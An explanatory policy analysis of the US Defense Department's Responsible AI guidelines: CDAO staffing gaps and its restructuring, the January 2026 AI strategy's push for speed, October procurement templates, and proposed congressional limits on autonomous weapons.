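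Even a fully staffed division could not work closely with every project, so its main value is in work that many teams can use at once. CSIAC's *The DoDs Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024) describes one of the division's roles as bringing components together to develop and recommend best practices. The division must also maintain toolkits and build new tools. Its seven vacancies probably do the most harm to this shared work, because a project team that can't get an answer from the division may not find one anywhere else.

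It is harder to show that the vacancies have delayed the guidelines. Bureaucracy Times reports that DOD aimed to finish 76 percent of the Pathway's tasks by fiscal year 2025. By April 2026, the department had finished only about 55 percent. A larger division might have moved faster, but many of those tasks belong to other offices.

CDAO officials told GAO that the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" during its restructuring. The government's wider job cuts may have contributed to the vacancies, but they do not appear to fully explain them. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that DOD's civilian workforce shrank by 10.7 percent between December 2024 and January 2026, whereas 70 percent of the division's ten positions were vacant. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since CDAO may never have filled all ten.

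CDAO has also been recruiting for other work. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told DefenseScoop that he was on a "recruiting binge" to rebuild the office after many senior leaders and technical staff left, and that he set aside time every week to contact and interview candidates. If CDAO could hire people to build AI but expected the Responsible AI positions to stay empty, the vacancies partly reflect its priorities. That is only a reasonable suspicion, because Michael may have been speaking some months before or after February 2026.

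### CDAO's move under research and engineering

The restructuring followed a memorandum of 14 August 2025, in which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved CDAO from directly under himself to Michael's office. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move an effective demotion. The move reversed DOD's December 2021 decision, when then-Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks wanted the new office close to the top to give it more power. Feinberg reasoned that a single official in charge of AI research, development and use could deliver working systems sooner.

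Some analysts worried that the change would add bureaucratic barriers to fielding AI and signal that DOD cared less about it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of CDAO's predecessor, thought troops would conclude, "This isn't a priority." The worry has some precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly felt that the arrangement had "impeded its influence", and Congress later ordered the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary.

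CDAO's leaders disagree. Andrew Mapes, its acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office work much more quickly and, if anything, made AI more prominent. For example, he said CDAO no longer has to run its own business office. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, similarly said in GovCIO's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation* that the office can now work across DOD's innovation organizations in a way it could not before.

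Mapes and Stanley were unlikely to criticize their own boss's reorganization, but it is believable that sharing a business office saves resources. However, both they and the critics were mainly discussing how fast DOD can field AI. CDAO could deliver new software faster even with only three people in the division that helps teams assess it. The best-documented consequence of the move for Responsible AI so far is that CDAO officials cited the restructuring as a reason not to expect new staff.

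The move might still help if CDAO's staff and Michael's disagree about the testable requirements that Directive 3000.09 tells them to work out, because Michael can now settle the dispute. But he is also one of the senior reviewers of autonomous weapons, and he now supervises the office that writes the guidance on whether the weapons' AI follows the ethical principles. He may get CDAO's advice more easily, but its staff may find it harder to tell him things he doesn't want to hear.

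### The second recommendation and Congress

In its second October recommendation, GAO called on CDAO to address Responsible AI workforce needs to help DOD meet its own objectives. The summary of the recommendation does not specify a number of staff. Hiring seven people would be the obvious way to meet those needs, but CDAO could also borrow specialists from the components, pay contractors or reduce the division's workload.

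DOD concurred, although CDAO expected that it would not hire. Both can hold if DOD plans to wait until the restructuring is over or to meet the need without filling the vacancies. GAO will have to judge whether DOD has done enough, and a small step such as writing a new staffing plan would be much easier than making seven appointments.

GAO's suggestion to Congress covers earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. The workforce recommendations come from a December 2023 report, in which GAO found that DOD could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions required AI skills.

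DOD had defined a set of AI "work roles", each with its own tasks and necessary skills. It had not made anyone responsible for the remaining steps, which included entering the roles into personnel databases, creating a qualification program and updating its guidance. These steps affect whether teams can find the knowledgeable staff they asked for. For example, the Navy might employ a computer scientist who has spent three years testing image-recognition software. If the database lists her only as a computer scientist, an Army team that needs someone with her experience has little chance of finding her.

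GAO made three recommendations in that report, and DOD partially concurred with them:

- CDAO should assign responsibility for the remaining steps. DOD estimated in August 2024 that it would complete its actions on this by the end of March 2027.
- CDAO should set a timeline for those steps. DOD planned to enter the work roles by September 2026, but added that it needed more money to carry out the recommendation fully.
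- The Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness should bring the department's workforce plan into line with its strategy. GAO considers this partially addressed, because a newer plan includes pilot projects for hiring AI talent but DOD's plans still use inconsistent terms.

By September 2025, DOD had given GAO no further information on any of the three. DOD's target date for entering the work roles has since passed.

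If Congress acted on GAO's suggestion, DOD would be legally required to finish this work. The suggestion covers the older recommendations, so a law that followed it closely would not require CDAO to fill the seven vacancies. Such a law also might not be enough for the work roles unless Congress provided the extra money DOD said it needed.

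## Whether the guidelines slow or speed military AI

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the military should accept more risk from AI to field it faster. The Pathway, by contrast, is based on the idea that Responsible AI gets systems into use sooner because people adopt what they trust. There is little evidence for either view. Hegseth named no project that the guidelines had delayed, and GAO's survey did not measure whether following them raised adoption. Others, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, want strict regulation of AI in weapons regardless of whether it slows fielding.

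### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 9 January as a six-page memorandum from Hegseth. It was one of three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation from that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's note for defense contractors. Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force across all components and set deadlines:

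- Seven "pace-setting projects", one of them on AI agents for battle management, each get a single accountable leader. They report progress monthly and hold a first demonstration with users within six months.
- Each military department, combatant command and defense agency picks at least three more projects within 30 days.
- CDAO arranges with vendors to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
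- CDAO sets benchmarks for "model objectivity", a primary criterion for buying models, within 90 days (early April).
- The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment puts "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (early July).

The last two orders come from a passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'". In it, Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful. He also required models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A usage policy lists what a vendor's customers may not do with its product. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over such limits was before a federal appeals court in October.

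The objectivity test makes more sense for chatbots than for much of what GAO surveyed. Software that marks armored vehicles in drone video, for example, does not answer prompts, and its output has no political slant to adjust.

"Any lawful use" applies more widely, but it concerns what a contract permits. A team could have permission to use a model for anything lawful and still define the uses it has tested, as the "reliable" principle requires. But removing a vendor's limits takes away an outside check, which leaves DOD's own guidelines as the main restraint on uses that are lawful but unwise.

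### What the strategy left standing

Hegseth did not rescind any earlier Responsible AI document by name. He told CDAO to make sure all existing AI policy guidance aligned with the memorandum but, unlike in many of his other orders, set no deadline. CDAO was still tracking the Pathway's 64 tasks in April, and in October DOD agreed to give the Responsible AI council a charter, according to Bot Mutiny. Both suggest that the department did not think the strategy had ended the older program.

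Hegseth went further in a speech on 12 January. According to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he said that "effective immediately" Responsible AI would mean truthful AI that the department uses securely and within the law. He also said, "Gone are the days of equitable AI".

"Equitable", one of the five ethical principles, concerns unintended bias, though Hegseth associated the word with diversity programs and social justice. If a vehicle detector works well on one country's roads and badly on another's because of its training images, reducing that bias also makes it more accurate, which Hegseth wants. An official who heard the speech might well decide that checking for bias was no longer welcome, even though the speech did not formally cancel the principle.

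Defense One (2026) read the strategy as listing Responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" to eliminate. The memorandum is less explicit, since its passage on blockers covers data sharing, security approvals, testing, certification, contracting, hiring and "other policies" that inhibit rapid fielding. Responsible AI has a separate passage, although "other policies" is broad enough to include the tenets.

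The monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may be the larger threat to the guidelines. Hegseth told Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, to set up the board, which can waive requirements that are not in statute. Neither the tenets nor Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive either.

### The October procurement guidance

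On 20 October 2026, DOD's contracting policy chief, John Tenaglia, sent acquisition leaders templates for buying large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the templates apply two principles from a 2025 executive order, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

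Complying with the White House's directives is mandatory, but components can adapt the wording to the purchase and its risk. (Separate AI contract rules from the General Services Administration were due to take effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.)

The templates cover each stage of a purchase: choosing which transparency requirements apply, telling vendors what documents to supply, and writing the obligations into the contract. DOD had planned similar clauses for Responsible AI.

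Buyers must also get enough information from a vendor to judge whether its model complies. This does not resolve the Air Force's complaint about opaque proprietary models, because documents on political neutrality will not show whether a vehicle detector's training data included snow. Tenaglia also acknowledges in the guidance that a contractor further from the original developer will usually have less information to give.

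The requirement adds paperwork in the same year that Hegseth was trying to remove it. The department will evidently accept some delay to get qualities its leaders consider important, so its disagreement with the older guidelines is partly about which qualities matter.

### Hegseth's case for speed

Hegseth's argument has three premises: military AI is a race, DOD's committee cycles take months or years, and moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

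Some people who disagree with him about the guidelines support the first premise. GAO also warns that adversaries are investing heavily in military AI. According to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Michael thinks the department has historically used too little of it.

An army gains little by being first to field an unreliable target recognizer. Hegseth argues that whoever improves fastest will win, so he wants troops to try new software early and report what fails. That is a good argument when failures do little harm, as in an exercise. It also depends on someone noticing the failures, and three of the ten officials in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems.

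The second premise is believable for defense buying in general. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also describes a "lagging pace" in acquiring innovative technologies. Hegseth's examples include contractors who deliver years late, startups that can't find the right office, and two companies that had to sue for a chance to compete, but none of these involves the Responsible AI guidelines.

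Few steps in the guidelines require a project to wait for anyone. The toolkit is voluntary, and the senior review covers only some autonomous weapons. Hegseth abolished three innovation councils in the speech, but the Responsible AI Working Council was not one of them. That council's pause in 2024 and 2025 is a crude test of his premise. If its meetings had been slowing projects, a long break should have helped, but officials from four components described difficulties instead. However, officials had little reason to tell GAO about a project that went faster without the meetings.

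In Hegseth's defense, the guidelines could cause many small delays, such as when one team spends a week on documentation, another waits for a lawyer, and a vendor decides not to bid. DOD took this possibility seriously and, in the Pathway, told CDAO to estimate how much delay a new review procedure might cause. But the size of the delay would have to be measured, and Hegseth gave no figure.

### When testing is worth the wait

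The third premise matters most, because a careful test could still be worth the time even if the other two are true. Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. He also did not limit the claim to particular kinds of system.

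A hypothetical example shows what the claim depends on. An Army team finishes its vehicle-recognition software two months before winter. Of the 100 armored vehicles that pass each month, analysts find 70 without the software, and the software finds 95. But the software may have a flaw that would cut its count to 40 in snow. The team can field it now or first spend two months on a test that would certainly find the flaw, if it exists, and let engineers fix it.

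Waiting two months to test the software means losing 25 vehicles a month, or 50 in all. If the software has the flaw and nobody notices, fielding it untested means losing 55 vehicles a month, or 220 over a four-month winter. Testing first is therefore better if the chance of a flaw is above 50/220, about 23 percent. If monitoring exposes the flaw and engineers fix it within a month, the loss is only 55 vehicles, and testing first is better only if the chance of a flaw is above 91 percent. The table also includes a two-week test.

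| Length of test | Chance of a flaw that justifies testing first, if nobody notices it all winter | The same, if monitoring leads to a fix within a month |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 23% | 91% |
| Two weeks | 6% | 23% |

Hegseth's premise holds for a long test of software that someone will monitor closely, but it is much less convincing for a short test of software that nobody will check. Good monitoring makes it safer to field software early, so a commander who wants speed has a reason to follow the guidelines on monitoring.

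The example also treats every error as a missed vehicle, which suits a surveillance tool. If software in a gunner's sight wrongly marks a bus as a target, an update the following month can't undo the harm to the passengers. Moving slowly can also cause permanent harm, as when soldiers die because a defensive system arrived late. Neither kind of harm always outweighs the other, which is a good reason to decide system by system instead of adopting Hegseth's premise as a general rule.

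His deadline for new models makes testing harder in any case. If CDAO has to deploy a model within 30 days of its public release, testers have at most 30 days to test it unless the vendor gives them early access.

### The case that trust speeds adoption

According to GAO, the Pathway argues that Responsible AI speeds adoption by fostering trust and accuracy, which overcome people's hesitancy. GAO itself also says that DOD needs to develop AI responsibly if troops are to adopt it quickly and confidently.

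The argument assumes that people use what they trust and that following the guidelines makes them trust a system more. It also assumes that faster adoption saves more time than following the guidelines takes.

Use of AI could rise a great deal without any increase in trust, because commanders can order people to use software and Hegseth's strategy creates strong incentives to use AI. CDAO is to measure how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help missions, and future funding will depend mainly on those measures. Exercises that do not meaningfully include AI face a budget review.

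A defender of the Pathway can answer that people may use a system without relying on it. An analyst who is required to use the recognizer but does not trust it may check every image again by hand. The unit would then save no time, despite high usage figures.

It is less clear whether the guidelines themselves create trust. Soldiers will probably judge a system by how it performs in front of them, and few will read its training-data records. Following the guidelines can also reduce trust. If a test shows that the recognizer misses most vehicles in snow, analysts should stop relying on it in winter. Adoption would fall, but the guidelines would have worked as intended, because people should trust a system as much as its performance warrants.

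Maven became a flagship project even though it lacked well-defined requirements at first, so it fits the Pathway's argument poorly. It might have spread sooner with such requirements.

### What evidence would settle it

GAO's study doesn't establish which of the two arguments is right. EconoTimes and Eisner report how many officials described oversight bodies, requirements, risks and monitoring plans, but they don't report comparisons of planned and actual delivery dates or of how many people used each system. The survey also predates the strategy, so it can't show whether Hegseth's approach has sped up projects.

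DOD has not been good at collecting this kind of evidence. GAO found in its report on AI purchases that department policy did not require officials to record lessons learned. A team that was delayed by a review, or avoided a bad purchase because of one, may have left no record that others can find.

Hegseth's strategy requires CDAO to measure how quickly the pace-setting projects deploy AI, and to track and rank the wider set of projects by speed and impact. If CDAO also recorded which teams had testable requirements and a monitoring plan, it could compare the delivery dates and later use of their systems with those of other teams. That could help show whether the guidelines slow or speed military AI.

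Comparing development times could mislead, because teams building weapons may follow the guidelines more closely and also take longer for unrelated reasons. CDAO could reduce this problem by comparing similar projects, such as two recognition systems at the same stage of development. It would also need to count errors, since a widely used system that is often wrong would otherwise look like a success.

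### The case for binding limits

Some critics think both arguments focus too much on speed. Eisner reports that AI researchers and international organizations have long called for strict regulation of AI weapons that could become unpredictable or operate with little human control. She cites the International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war. The critics argue that such weapons could endanger soldiers and civilians and cause wars to escalate quickly.

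GAO's findings give this position some support. Four of ten officials reported requirements that did not align with the tenets, and this broke no rule. The strategy provides a second and probably better argument. Hegseth announced a new meaning for Responsible AI in a single speech, and a later secretary could change it again just as easily. Guidelines that depend on the current leadership are least reliable when that leadership is impatient, which is when safeguards are most likely to matter.

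DOD already has a binding policy for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, and the laws of war apply whatever its guidelines contain. But the directive is DOD's own policy, so DOD can replace it, and the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive parts of it.

Another objection is that the United States would be restraining itself while its adversaries did not. This objection is strongest against limits that would make a weapon less effective, and much weaker against a requirement to test whether the weapon works, since an army gains nothing by fielding a weapon that fails.

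Binding limits would also fit Hegseth's definition better than the voluntary guidelines do. He wants AI that the department can use for any lawful purpose, and Congress can change which uses are lawful.

### What Congress could do

Congress could make the tenets binding in several ways. Copying them into a statute would work badly, because a project manager can't comply with a sentence about global norms. Congress could instead order DOD to turn the relevant tenets into an instruction by a certain date, although DOD has missed such deadlines before. A stronger option would be to withhold money for fielding a system until a named official certifies that testers have checked it against written requirements and that someone has the staff to monitor it. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive any requirement in a statute.

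The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed something narrower in its draft of the annual defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing senior review of autonomous weapons into law, with criteria for testing. It would also require that:

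- human operators can supervise the systems, intervene and shut them down
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control
- the people in control receive adequate monitoring data
- the systems keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets
- the systems operate in line with the law of armed conflict, treaties, rules of engagement and DOD policy

These provisions would make much of the governable and traceable principles legally binding for the systems they cover. They would only partly do so for the tenet on warfighter trust, because giving an operator live data does not replace checking outputs against the ground truth. They also would not require a team to write the tenets into its requirements.

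The draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could supply some of the missing evidence on Hegseth's third premise by showing how often systems go wrong and how serious the results are. The repository would need honest reporting from teams whose funding may depend on looking successful.

The committee's draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. The draft largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the text. The committee also urged DOD to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its members apparently see legal limits and rapid adoption as compatible.

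The draft would make DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, responsible for checking that the systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The office has lost most of its staff, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Without more money, it would have to test each system less thoroughly or make projects wait longer. A long wait would give critics of the guidelines an example of delay, which they now lack.

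By 15 October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, Allison McManus was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails, in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The committee's provisions will bind DOD only if both chambers pass them in the same final text and the president signs it.
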